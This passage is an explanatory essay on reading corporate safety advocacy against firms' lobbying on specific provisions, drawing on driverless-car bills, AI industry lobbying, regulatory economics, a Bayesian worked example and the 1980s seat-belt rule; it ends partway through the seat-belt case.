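# Reading corporate safety advocacy as evidence of what firms want to lock in

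## What firms say about safety and the records they leave

Companies that make cars, software or artificial intelligence (AI) often call in public for safety rules, and many also work with lawmakers on the wording of those rules. What they seek from lawmakers does not always match what they say in public. In early 2017 General Motors was backing bills in several American states that would let only carmakers run fleets of driverless taxis. *GM bill is self-driving and self-interested* (Lowy, 2017) reports that Harry Lightsey, a senior GM lobbyist, defended the limit by saying that another company's unsafe car could do great harm and make the public lose trust in the technology. A coalition of rivals that included Ford, Uber and Waymo, the driverless-car company under Google's parent Alphabet, replied that the bills would favour one company and keep life-saving inventions off the road. A Waymo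 spokesman used the word "anticompetitive", according to Fox Business' *GM, Tech Industry at Loggerheads Over Self-Driving Cars*.

Both sides spoke of safety, so no one could have told them apart from their public statements alone. They disagreed over a clause about who could operate the cars. Comparing a firm's public statements with the clauses it works on may show an analyst which clauses the firm wants to fix in law, which it wants to keep out, and how far anyone can rely on its stated commitments. A mismatch does not prove bad faith. The firm may believe its own warnings, it may have settled for the rule that could pass, or it may have good reason to fear that a regulator would abuse a broader power.

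### Terms

Safety advocacy is what a firm says in public in favour of safety or safety rules, such as a brewer's advertisements against drunk driving. A lobbying position is what a firm asks lawmakers or regulators to do with a particular text, such as when the brewer's lobbyist asks a state senator to vote against a lower blood-alcohol limit. That request need not contradict the advertisements, since the brewer may doubt that the lower limit would save anyone. One document can contain both advocacy and a lobbying position. Reuters' *GM and Toyota Are Lobbying Congress for Looser Self-Driving Car Rules* (2017) covers written testimony to a committee of the House of Representatives in which Mike Abelson, a GM vice-president, warned of thousands of preventable deaths, which is safety advocacy, and asked for changes to federal car-safety rules, which is a lobbying position.

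A provision is a single clause of a law or rule that someone can support, oppose or reword separately from the rest. For example, a town ordinance on swimming pools may have a provision that sets the height of the fence. A pool builder can fully support requiring fences and still argue for a height thirty centimetres lower.

A testing permit lets a firm try a product in public before selling it or putting it into service, and a deployment permit allows ordinary service. The two are like a learner driver's permit and a full driving licence. California keeps them separate for driverless cars. Under the rule *Manufacturer's Permit to Test Autonomous Vehicles That Do Not Require a Driver*, a manufacturer must apply to the state's motor-vehicle department to test cars with nobody inside. The text that the California DMV (2025) later proposed would keep such cars out of ordinary service until the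 manufacturer has applied for a further permit.

Licensing means that a firm or product needs a government's approval before the firm may operate or release the product. A restaurant, for example, needs a liquor licence to serve wine. Pre-market approval is a form of licensing applied to each product. A drug company cannot sell a new medicine until the regulator has reviewed the evidence and approved it. Under self-certification, the maker declares that its product meets the standard, and the government checks afterwards, if at all. American carmakers self-certify with a label inside the driver's door.

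Liability determines who pays after something has gone wrong. A grocer who leaves a spill on the floor may have to pay for a customer's broken wrist. A third-party evaluator is an outside body that tests a firm's product or safety practice and reports the result, like the laboratory whose mark appears on a toaster.

Preemption means that a national law overrides state laws. A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states go further, as with the minimum wage, which many American states set above the federal level. A federal ceiling forbids stricter state rules, which is why no state may require its own version of the nutrition panel on packaged food. A firm that asks for "one national standard" is usually asking for a ceiling, but has not yet said how strict that standard should be. In the extreme case, federal law would block state rules without setting any standard in their place.

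### What a firm can lock in

A firm locks in an arrangement that suits it by having it fixed in law. The clearest example is restricting entry to the market. The GM bills would have done this openly by reserving the business for carmakers. A licence with a high fee or a long queue can also restrict entry, with no mention of competitors.

A firm can also try to lock in the test for what counts as safe, which some firms will be closer to passing than others. Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine, reports that California's 2026 rules require 50,000 miles of testing for a light vehicle with a safety driver aboard, another 50,000 without one, and a structured written case that the vehicle and its operation are safe. Those miles provide real evidence about safety, but they also raise a barrier to newcomers, who must pay for testing that an established operator may already have done. If a firm supports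 the requirement, an analyst cannot tell from that support alone whether the firm values the safety standard or the barrier.

Safety proposals also differ in who judges whether a firm has complied. The firm makes the first judgment under self-certification, an agency makes it under licensing, and a judge or jury makes it under liability. Under third-party evaluation, it falls to a body whose independence may depend on who hires it. A firm can accept a demanding standard in full and still get most of what it wants through the choice of who applies it.

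Finally, a firm can limit how strict any later rule may be, usually through preemption that sets a ceiling, which also binds future state legislatures. The limit matters most in a young industry, where lawmakers write rules before anyone knows what the product will do. For this reason, Eric Paul Dennis, an analyst at the Center for Automotive Research, cautioned states against haste in 2017. He told Fox Business that the products in question would not arrive before 2021, and that by then knowledge might have changed enough to make the laws obsolete. An obsolete law is a bigger problem if it bars stricter rules than if legislators can still amend it, because the bar protects whoever was comfortable with the law when it passed.

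None of this implies a low motive. A firm that thinks a rule is right will also want it to last.

### Records in a firm's own words

Speeches, essays, testimony and advertising are the easiest records to find, and the firm chooses every word in them. They are good evidence of the reasons a firm wants the public to connect with its position, but they usually contain little detail about legal provisions. General Motors' *Safely Developing Self-Driving Cars in Oregon*, a handout for Oregon lawmakers, is a fair example. It asked for a "safe, measured approach", predicted fewer deaths and proposed welcoming "responsible parties", but did not define who would count as responsible. Testimony is somewhat more reliable than a handout, since committee members can question the witness and knowingly false statements to Congress are a crime.

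Comment letters, which firms file when an agency asks for views on a proposed rule, stick closer to the rule's text because a useful letter has to address particular clauses. But firms know that rivals and judges will read these letters, and they may ask for more than they expect to get. An amendment request is better evidence because it shows which words a firm wants removed or added. It also affects how to interpret the firm's later statements. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, summarized AI firms' policy positions, largely from press reports and published letters. By its account, the AI company Anthropic raised concerns about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill of 2024, lawmakers softened key provisions, and the company then gave the bill cautious support. Interpreting that support requires knowing which provisions were softened.

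Much of this communication is spoken, and outsiders learn of it only when a participant describes it. Lightsey denied that GM had urged the 2017 bills on anyone, but several lawmakers told Lowy that GM's lobbyists had asked them to introduce the bills. Lawmakers have reputations to protect too, but these lawmakers were in different states and contradicted his denial with the same account.

Leaked drafts show the wording that a firm or its allies would choose before opponents can influence it. But the leaker chooses which version to release and when. A draft's sponsors may also have expected to trim it, and a firm can disown it. Repeated wording is weaker evidence of the same kind, but it is harder to disown. Lightsey knew of at least ten states where lawmakers were circulating the language of a Michigan law that GM regarded as a model.

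### Lobbying disclosures

Federal lobbying reports are the most systematic American record, but they are a poor source for firms' positions. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, lobbyists who meet certain thresholds must register and then report every quarter. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), they report the chambers and agencies they contacted, the names of the lobbyists, their income or spending to the nearest $10,000, and the specific issues they worked on. A bill number alone is not enough, because a client may care about only one or two provisions of a long bill. But the Act does not require anyone to disclose which side the client took, and neither do most state laws, as Hall, Basseches and colleagues (2024) point out in *CHORUS*. Some states' records do include positions, and Hall and colleagues gathered more than 13 million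 of them from lobbying and testimony records in 17 state legislatures.

Lobbying reports for Congress omit which side a firm took, so researchers have to infer it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Interest Group Positions on Legislation*, had a language model read the descriptions in reports from 2009 to 2022. Where the text was too vague, a second model estimated the position from the network of lobbyists, clients, bills and legislators. Only 82,421 of the 279,104 positions came from the text. About two-thirds of the total were classed as "engage" rather than support or opposition, and that class covers both amending a bill and only monitoring it. Kim and colleagues merged the two because their network model was markedly less accurate on amendments. This limits the data's use here, because a firm that rewrites a clause is in the same class as one that only watches.

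They also checked their results against MapLight's *Bill Positions*, a database of support and opposition drawn from company websites, press releases and testimony. The two sources agreed in 91% of the 1,182 cases where both covered the same group and bill. So the positions groups take on whole bills when lobbying mostly match the ones they take in public. Any gap between a firm's advocacy and its lobbying is more likely to concern particular provisions of a bill, which neither dataset covers.

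Two firms' reported totals can also cover different activities. The Act's own definitions exclude state lobbying and "grass-roots" campaigns, such as advertisements that urge citizens to contact their representatives, but companies may instead elect to report under tax-law definitions, which include both. Absence from the register doesn't prove that a company did no lobbying, or even that it spent little. *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US* (2026) treats companies that never appear as having spent no more than the reporting thresholds, $16,000 a quarter on in-house lobbying or $3,500 on an outside firm. That is slightly too strong, because registration also depends on having someone who makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least a fifth of their working time for the client on lobbying. The House guidance describes a law firm that can exceed $3,500 and still stay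 off the register because no single lawyer meets both conditions.

Within those limits the reports are fairly reliable. *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, sampled 101 quarterly reports and estimated that lobbyists could document their income or spending for 94% of reports, though about 22% may not have properly disclosed a lobbyist's earlier government job. The audit does not test whether lobbyists left out some of their lobbying. Even an accurate total does not show which policies a firm lobbied for. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, and notes that AI companies differ on regulation, with some favouring more oversight.

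### Associations, campaign money and conduct

A firm can lobby through a trade association. The federal lobbying report then names the association as the client, and names a member only if that member pays more than $5,000 in the quarter towards the lobbying and takes an active part in planning or directing it. In one example from U.S. House of Representatives guidance, a member pays $30,000 a month towards an association's lobbying, informally shares its list of legislative priorities and answers the lobbyists' occasional questions, yet does not count as an active participant. The member must include the lobbying share of its dues in its own reported total, but that total does not show what lobbying the dues paid for.

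Unlike the filings, association letters take sides, which makes them more informative. They show a position the association was willing to sign, but they don't show which members pressed for it and which went along. The Future of Life Institute lists Meta as an opponent of New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety bill, based on statements and letters from groups that Meta had co-founded or belonged to. That is a reasonable first guess, but a letter or amendment request from Meta itself would be much better evidence.

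Campaign money shows whom a firm wants in office, but it doesn't directly show what the firm wants in a bill. Campaign Legal Center, an advocacy group that wants tighter limits on political money, counted more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors ahead of the 2026 midterm elections (*The AI Industry's Influence Operation*, 2026). The money went to super PACs, which may spend without limit on elections but must report their donors, and to "dark money" groups, which don't have to report theirs. The total includes money from opposing camps. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by technology executives and investors, favours lighter regulation, while Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that advocates AI safety.

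Both camps use groups that can keep their donors private. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) describes one, Build American AI, which is an offshoot of Leading the Future. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticises the safety side for the same practice. Spending can be hidden too. *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) summarises a complaint that the Campaign Legal Center filed in May 2026, alleging that two super PACs in the Leading the Future network had used shell companies to hide how they spent their money.

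Of these records, a firm's conduct after a law passes takes longest to appear and is hardest to fake. A firm may comply early, apply the rule where it does not have to, ask for delay, sue, or carry on as before. Uber belonged to the Self-Driving Coalition for Safer Streets, which opposed the GM bills. In 2016 Uber had run self-driving cars in San Francisco without the state permit, and a California bill then proposed fines of up to $25,000 a day for doing so, Fox Business reported. Uber argued at the time that the permit rule did not cover cars with a person at the wheel. Conduct needs interpretation like the other records, because a firm that defies a rule may sincerely read it differently, and a firm that obeys may only be avoiding the fine.

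## How to infer a firm's aims from the provisions it works on

Economists have offered several reasons why a firm may serve its own interest by asking a government to regulate it, and each gives an analyst something to look for in a provision. Political scientists warn, however, that a firm's position on a bill may reveal little about what it would choose if it were unconstrained.

### Why a firm might want a rule

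The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that industries usually acquire their own regulation, which then works mainly for their benefit. He asked why a powerful industry would seek rules from the state when it could seek money. American oil refiners, for example, benefited from quotas on imported oil. Stigler estimated that the quotas cost consumers $5 billion or more a year, and that $2.5 billion in cash would have suited the industry just as well. But the refiners would have had to share the cash with every newcomer, and controls on entry keep newcomers out. Stigler therefore expected every industry with enough political power to try to control entry to its market.

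One of Stigler's tests involved state limits on the size and weight of trucks, which had an obvious public purpose. By the early 1930s every American state had such limits, and trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railroads. Stigler found that states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, where rail journeys were longer (so that trucks competed less with trains), and where a larger share of roads had a good surface. The link with rail journeys suggests that railroads were protecting their business, and the link with road surfaces suggests that states were protecting weak roads. Together the three factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

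An industry's control over its own regulation is usually called regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler did not use the phrase in the article. His claim was too sweeping. He treated burdensome regulations as exceptions, and he conceded that his statistics on occupational licensing were not robust. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's theory, later made the point more modestly. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he holds that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still favour large firms. For example, proving to the American drug regulator that a new medicine is safe and effective is expensive, and an established company can bear the expense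 more easily than a small one.

Bruce Yandle came to a similar view inside the government. In 1976 he joined a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations, expecting industry to oppose the expensive ones. Some industry representatives instead feared he would succeed in getting rid of them. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explained this using the example of laws that once closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they removed the legal competition. The Baptists' reasons were respectable, so legislators could cite them in public.

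The bootleggers needed a particular version of the law. Yandle wrote in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that they wanted to limit competition, "not intake". A ban on Sunday drinking would not have helped them, though many Baptists might have welcomed it. He concluded that commercial backers usually care more about a regulation's details than its broad principle, which is the main reason to study provisions rather than whole bills.

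Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when a firm can profit by raising its rivals' costs. Suppose a new product standard adds $1 to the leading firm's cost per unit and $6 to its smaller rivals' cost. The rivals cut their output, and the market price rises by $2. The leader now makes an extra $1 on every unit, even if it sells no more than before. In general, the strategy is profitable if the price the leader can charge at its old output rises by more than its average cost. It works best where customers have few alternatives, since a cut in the rivals' output then raises the price more. The rivals don't have to go out of business, and the leader doesn't have to lose money first, as it would in a price war.

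Firms can also raise rivals' costs without the government's help. *Exclusion and Antitrust* recounts an allegation that in 1914 the aluminium producer Alcoa contracted with electric utilities to withhold power from its competitors. For the leading firm, a mandatory standard has the advantage that the state enforces it. Salop and Scheffman add that where newcomers cannot easily enter, a rule that raises every firm's costs equally can still increase the whole industry's profits.

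### Cheap talk and limited options

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that such statements can be credible but don't generally lead to good outcomes. Their credibility depends largely on whether the speaker would gain from lying. A driver who waves another car across a narrow bridge has no reason to mislead, so the other driver can believe the wave. A used-car seller would praise a good car and a bad one in the same words. A firm's call for "sensible regulation" is more like the seller's praise, since firms with quite different aims can make it.

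A costly signal is something a firm is unlikely to say or do unless it is sincere, because the firm loses something by it. A two-year warranty on a used car is a costly signal because it would ruin a dishonest seller whose cars kept breaking down, but would cost an honest seller less. Backing a rule that the firm already follows is therefore a poor signal, and so is backing a rule that hurts the firm but hurts its rivals so much more that the firm gains overall.

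Even a sincere position that requires sacrifice may not reveal what a firm wants most. Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, studied employers' part in creating the American welfare state and described a "problem of preferences". Lawmakers consider only a few options at a time. If both options before them are strict, a firm that would prefer no rule will back the milder one, and its support shows only that it prefers that option to the other. Hacker and Pierson apply the same reasoning to power, since a group can win the final vote between two options it dislikes after losing the more important fight over which options were considered.

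The best-documented example is the passage of Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people. *The “Problem of Preferences”* (Broockman, 2012) draws on private papers, recorded telephone calls and minutes of closed committee meetings to argue that organised business and its allies never wanted the programme. After the Democrats' landslide in 1964, these opponents could no longer stop it, so they promoted smaller alternatives. The American Medical Association, the doctors' lobby, spent nearly $1 million advertising its own plan for the poor, and John Byrnes, a Republican congressman, drafted a voluntary insurance scheme. Wilbur Mills, who chaired the House committee, unexpectedly combined both with the administration's plan. The alternatives meant to limit Medicare made the law much larger, and a historian who read only the final bill would conclude that its opponents had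 helped to write it.

In *Ascertaining Business's Interests and Political Preferences* (2019), Broockman recommends comparing what a group says at different times and to different audiences. For example, the Illinois Manufacturers' Association told Congress in 1964 that Medicare was "socialistic legislation". It also signed a joint statement by manufacturers that asked for changes to the Medicare bill without objecting to it overall. Someone who read only the joint statement might have thought the association was indifferent to the bill or even supported it.

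Peter Swenson (2018), in *Misrepresented Interests*, argues instead that business was deeply divided over Medicare. He says scholars mistook the official positions of national associations for the opinions of businesses, and wrongly dismissed real support for moderate reform as camouflage. Researchers on climate policy disagree in a similar way. Grumbach (2015), in *Polluting industries as climate protagonists*, challenged the assumption that firms prefer market-based climate rules to the status quo. *A Snowball's Chance in Hell?* (Cambridge University Press) offers a simpler explanation for the oil majors' support, which is that they also sell gas, and a price on carbon would help gas take customers from coal. On that account, their support is both genuine and self-interested. Someone who treats all support as tactical will miss cases like this, though the Illinois manufacturers show that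 support can't always be taken at face value.

### Six questions to ask about a provision

From these arguments an analyst can draw six questions to put to any provision that a firm has supported, opposed or tried to reword.

1. Does the firm already do what the provision requires?
2. Who bears the cost?
3. Who decides whether a firm has complied, and may anyone else be stricter?
4. Can lawmakers or regulators tighten the rule later?
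5. What stricter rule was on the table?
6. Does the private text match the public statement, and which clauses are precise?

A firm's support for a requirement that it already meets reveals little by itself, but the form of the requirement can reveal more. A performance standard sets a result, such as a limit on emissions, and lets each firm choose how to achieve it, while a specification standard dictates the equipment. Yandle argues that a firm that already uses a technology, or holds the patent on it, is unlikely to favour performance standards, because they reward whoever finds the cheapest method. His favourite example is a 1977 clean-air law that required scrubbers, which clean exhaust gases, at every new coal-fired power plant, even those that burned clean coal. Eastern producers of high-sulphur coal celebrated because western producers of cleaner coal had lost much of their advantage.

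An analyst has to add up costs across the whole market, because a firm can make a visible sacrifice and still profit. In the early 1990s the timber company Weyerhaeuser restricted logging on 320,000 acres to comply with rules protecting the northern spotted owl. Efforts to save the owl also closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging, and lumber prices soared. Yandle cites a newspaper report that the company earned $86.6 million in one quarter, up 81% from a year earlier. He also treats grandfather clauses, which exempt existing plants from a new standard, as a clue that the standard had commercial backers, because only newcomers have to pay to meet it.

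A firm's request for one national rule is weak evidence of its motives, because its critics often want one too. Yandle notes that environmental groups find it easier to lobby for one federal law than to work in fifty state capitols. A request to bar states from adopting stricter rules is more informative, especially if the national rule is weak or missing. Firms also don't always prefer national rules. Hacker and Pierson argue that before the 1930s American employers had more influence over state governments than over the federal government, because state lawmakers feared that business would move elsewhere.

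An agency with the power to update a standard can respond to new dangers, but a number written into a statute stays until legislators change it. Firms have good reasons to want stable rules, for example when a factory will take ten years to pay for itself. They can also argue that it is too early to regulate at all. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that early laws on new technology can lock in early designs and entrench established firms, and would leave most problems to general law as judges develop it. A firm that holds this view consistently will oppose early rules that favour it as well as those that burden it. A firm that opposes new safety rules as premature but asks Congress to bar state rules permanently is itself seeking an early and lasting law.

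Support for a mild rule is better evidence of sincerity if the firm offered it before anyone had proposed a stricter one. Once a strict bill is likely to pass, even a firm that wants no rule has good reason to back the mild version. In Broockman's example, many drug companies supported the 2010 American health-care reform in exchange for concessions, although many of them seem to have preferred no reform at all. He also describes the opposite tactic, in which someone who likes a bill withholds support to win further changes. An analyst should therefore put the firm's statements and the progress of rival bills on one timeline, and treat opposition with the same caution as support.

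The public argument for a rule often depends on who is listening. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), an economist's review of Yandle's theory that draws on her years in government, finds that the moral arguments that win can vary dramatically from one administration to the next. The provisions a firm works on in private may vary less, and their exact wording shows which details someone cared about. Stigler gives an example from truck laws. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railroad stations, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. The number of stations made no difference to road wear. It mattered only to the railroads, because a truck that linked two stations competed with trains. Precise wording can also have an innocent cause, since a firm that fears arbitrary enforcement will want exact definitions.

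### A worked example

The answers to the six questions may support different conclusions, and Bayes' rule can combine them. It calculates the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence, using its probability beforehand and how likely the evidence would be if each hypothesis were true. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, recommend it for studying single cases, treating each probability as a rational degree of belief given limited information. In an appendix, they apply it to a study of the taxation of economic elites in unequal democracies.

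The first hypothesis is that an imaginary firm wants binding limits on its industry. The second is that it wants its present practice fixed in law and stricter rules kept out. An analyst who starts with no opinion gives each hypothesis 50%. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The firm first calls in public for regulation. The analyst judges that a firm that wanted binding limits would do this with probability 0.9, and that a firm that wanted its present practice fixed would do it with probability 0.8. By Bayes' rule the probability that the firm wants binding limits is now

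(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.53.

The public call has moved the analyst by only three points, because both kinds of firm would probably make it.

The analyst then learns that the firm asked lawmakers to strike out enforcement before harm, the government's power to penalise unsafe conduct before anyone has been hurt. A firm that wanted binding limits might still ask for this, perhaps because it distrusted the agency, so the analyst puts the probability of the request at 0.2 for such a firm and 0.6 for one that wanted to lock in its present practice. The probability that the firm wants binding limits falls from 53% to 27%.

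Finally, the firm supports a rule that costs it more than it costs its rivals. The analyst gives this a probability of 0.5 if the firm wants binding limits and 0.1 if it doesn't, so the probability that the firm wants them rises to 65%. The support outweighs the request on enforcement because it is five times as likely if the firm wants binding limits, whereas the request is only three times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. The order of the evidence doesn't affect the final figure.

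Other starting assumptions give different results:

| Assumption changed | After the public call | After the request on enforcement | After support for the costly rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 27% | 65% |
| Analyst starts at 20% | 22% | 9% | 32% |
| Analyst starts at 80% | 82% | 60% | 88% |
| A firm that wants binding limits makes the enforcement request with probability 0.4, not 0.2 | 53% | 43% | 79% |
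| A firm that wants its practice fixed supports the costly rule with probability 0.3, not 0.1 | 53% | 27% | 38% |

Two analysts who start at 20% and 80% both raise their estimates but still disagree. The last row shows how much the result depends on judging costs correctly. If the rule was cheaper for the firm than it looked, as the owl protections were for Weyerhaeuser, a firm with narrow aims might well support it, and the evidence that the firm wants binding limits largely disappears.

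The choice of hypotheses matters as much as the numbers. The hypotheses must be mutually exclusive, but there can be more than two. *Understanding Bayesianism* addresses both points in reply to doubts about the method. Suppose the analyst splits the first hypothesis into two versions, each starting at 25%. The firm wants binding limits in both, but in one it trusts the agency that would enforce them, and in the other it fears the agency would abuse its powers. A fearful firm makes the enforcement request with probability 0.6, the same as a firm that wants to lock in its present practice. After all three pieces of evidence, the fearful version stands at 59%, the trusting version at 20% and the wish to lock in present practice at 21%. An analyst who had not considered fear of the agency would have counted the request entirely against the firm.

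### Where the inference can fail

Multiplying pieces of evidence together, as the example does, is legitimate only if each adds something new. Suppose a trade association also asks lawmakers to remove enforcement before harm, as the firm did. If the analyst counts this as new evidence, the probability of binding limits drops from 27% to 11%. But if the firm drafted the association's letter, the letter was almost certain to match the firm's own request under either hypothesis, so the probability should stay at 27%. Press reports based on the same leaked document create the same problem.

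Leaks also distort the evidence when the leaker picks the most damaging draft. Suppose a firm wrote ten drafts of a bill, and each had a 0.2 chance of containing a suspicious clause if the firm wanted binding limits and a 0.6 chance if it wanted to lock in its present practice. An analyst who starts out 50% confident that the firm wants binding limits should drop to 25% after seeing the clause in a draft picked at random. If a hostile leaker searched all ten drafts for the worst one, the leaker would very likely find such a clause either way, so the analyst should drop only to 47%. This calculation treats the drafts as independent, which real drafts seldom are. Historians have an advantage here, since Broockman could read whole archives decades later.

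Firms also know that outsiders draw conclusions from their positions. If commentators treat support for a costly rule as proof of sincerity, a firm can support one that has no chance of passing without losing anything. Private statements can be tactical too. Byrnes recalled that General Motors had been fairly relaxed about Medicare, but Broockman replies that GM may have been downplaying the issue so that Byrnes would focus on bills that threatened the company more.

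"The firm wants" is shorthand. The engineers who write a safety plan, the lawyers who worry about lawsuits and the lobbyists who know what can pass may disagree, and outsiders see whichever view prevailed at the time. A speech and an amendment request may conflict only because different people wrote them. An analyst can check who signed a document and whether the chief executive later repeated its position, but often can establish what the firm did and not what it wanted.

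A more basic objection is that theories of self-interest can explain anything. A firm's support for a rule can be read as an attempt to exclude rivals, and its opposition as an attempt to save money. Yandle wrote that once someone has explained his theory, bootleggers and Baptists turn up everywhere, but a sceptic could take that as a sign that the theory rules out too little. Bayes' rule gives some protection, because applying it requires the analyst to say in advance what a well-meaning firm would probably have done in the same position. If a well-meaning firm would have done much the same, the firm's choice is weak evidence of self-interest.

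Finally, a provision may serve both the firm and the public. Early in the twentieth century, American employers wanted laws on compensation for workplace accidents because lawsuits were expensive and unpredictable. In a 1910 survey cited by Hacker and Pierson, 95% of the employers questioned favoured automatic compensation, and states quickly passed such laws. Even a standard that raises rivals' costs can benefit buyers if it improves the product enough. For this reason, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a study based on expert interviews, uses the term "capture" only when industry influence produces an outcome against the public interest. The firm's motive matters less for judging the provision than for predicting whether the firm will keep supporting it once compliance becomes expensive or someone proposes a stricter version.

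Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations that a firm is seeking capture, particularly those that companies make in their own interest. When Waymo called the GM bills anticompetitive, it was objecting to a restriction that could have kept its own cars out of the market.

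## Carmakers and seat-belt laws, 1984 to 1989

In the 1980s American carmakers campaigned for state laws requiring people to wear seat belts. The laws saved lives, and enough suitably worded ones would also have freed the carmakers from a federal rule they had fought for years. The dispute ended in 1989, so an analyst can compare what the carmakers' positions suggested at the time with what the firms did afterwards.

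### Standard 208 and the State Farm case

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 208 governs how a car protects its occupants in a crash. At first, in the late 1960s, it required only seat belts, which few people wore. Regulators then turned to automatic restraints, also called passive restraints, which protect people without any action on their part. These included airbags and automatic belts, which move into place when the door closes. In 1977 the government issued a version that required automatic restraints in the front seats of new cars and let each carmaker choose which kind to install.

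Most carmakers planned to fit automatic belts that people could detach, which cost less than airbags. That choice gave the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) a reason to withdraw the requirement in October 1981, early in the Reagan administration, because the agency could not find that such belts would bring more than minimal safety benefits.

Insurers sued, and in June 1983 the Supreme Court ruled for them in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard; Occupant Crash Protection* (1984), all nine justices agreed that even if detachable belts were useless, the agency should have considered requiring airbags or non-detachable belts before giving up on the rule. Five also thought the agency had dismissed detachable belts too quickly, because an automatic belt that someone has disconnected works by itself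 again once reconnected. The government could still withdraw the requirement if it gave better reasons.

### The carmakers' case for belts

The Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent agency, reopened the question and held hearings in late 1983. According to *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005), nearly every carmaker asked the department to drop the automatic-restraint requirement and called for belt laws. Albaum discloses in his foreword that he had been an officer of an insurance company that supported airbag requirements, so he is unlikely to have been too generous to the industry's arguments, some of which were strong.

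Carmakers argued that a belt protects its wearer in most kinds of crash, while an airbag helps mainly in frontal ones. NHTSA estimated that frontal impacts accounted for about 55% of front-seat deaths and injuries. Cars also already had belts, while airbags would take many years to spread as people replaced old vehicles. The Department estimated that front-seat airbags would add $320 to the cost of a car if makers produced a million sets a year. The carmakers' estimates were higher, but they assumed far smaller volumes. An automatic belt would add about $80, but GM predicted that people would disconnect them and that belt use would fall back to the old level. Helen Petrauskas of Ford told a hearing that there was "no such thing as an automatic system", since an airbag also worked best with a belt.

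The companies also warned that an inflating airbag could hurt a small child sitting too close to it. The Department admitted that it could not rule out child deaths, though it expected airbags to do more good than harm overall. Passenger airbags did kill children in the mid-1990s.

The Department's own estimates, which Albaum reproduces, show how much the argument for belt laws depended on people obeying them. The figures are for lives saved each year, beyond those belts were already saving, if every car had the equipment.

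| Protection | Low estimate | Midpoint | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbags alone | 3,780 | 6,190 | 8,630 |
| Airbags, with 12.5% of people wearing lap and shoulder belts | 4,570 | 6,830 | 9,110 |
| Automatic belts, 20% use | 520 | 750 | 980 |
| Belt laws in all states, 40% use | 2,830 | 3,220 | 3,590 |
| Belt laws in all states, 70% use | 5,920 | 6,720 | 7,510 |

At 70% belt use, belt laws would save about as many people as airbags, and at 40%, about half as many. But the laws would start working at once. The Department concluded that well-enforced belt laws would bring the greatest benefit soonest, at almost no extra cost, which was much of what the carmakers had argued.

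### The rule of July 1984

Elizabeth Dole, the Secretary of Transportation, announced the new rule on 11 July 1984. Carmakers had to fit automatic restraints to 10% of the cars they built for the American market after 1 September 1986. The share rose to 25% after the same date in 1987, 40% in 1988 and 100% in 1989. During the first three years, a car that protected its driver automatically with something other than a belt counted as one and a half cars. This credit rewarded carmakers for choosing airbags, which the rule never required.

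Dole (1984) said in *Statement by Secretary of Transportation Elizabeth Hanford Dole* that full compliance was "subject to only one condition". The Department would withdraw the requirement if states with two-thirds of the American population passed belt laws by 1 April 1989. Opponents called this exemption the "trapdoor", and the 16 most populous states could have triggered the exemption by themselves.

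Only laws that met the federal criteria would count. A law had to cover the driver and the front-seat passenger next to the door, excuse people only for medical reasons, and set a fine of at least $25. It also had to let courts reduce the damages awarded to an injured person who had not worn a belt. The state had to run education and evaluation programmes, and the law had to take effect by 1 September 1989.

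James Burnley, Dole's deputy, told Albaum that the Department's staff had come up with the exemption themselves, although it looks like something a carmaker's lobbyist would have written. When the Department asked for comments on versions of it in May 1984, carmakers generally objected to tying belt laws, which they wanted, to a restraint rule, which they did not. They also tended to object to the criteria for state laws. Their objection to the criteria is better evidence of their aims than their support for belt laws, because strict criteria made a belt law more effective but the exemption harder to get. It isn't conclusive, since a company that cared only about belt use might also have objected for fear that legislators would reject a strict bill.

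### Traffic Safety Now

After Dole's announcement the carmakers founded Traffic Safety Now to campaign for state belt laws. *Overview of NHTSA Passenger Car Campaign*, an appendix to a Transportation Research Board report, describes the organisation as the main stimulus for legislation in nearly all the states that passed belt laws after 1984. New York had acted earlier, at the urging of a medical coalition. In 1985 legislators introduced at least one belt bill in 47 of the 49 states that held sessions, according to CDC's *State Legislative Activities Concerning the Use of Seat Belts* (1985), and twelve states passed one that year.

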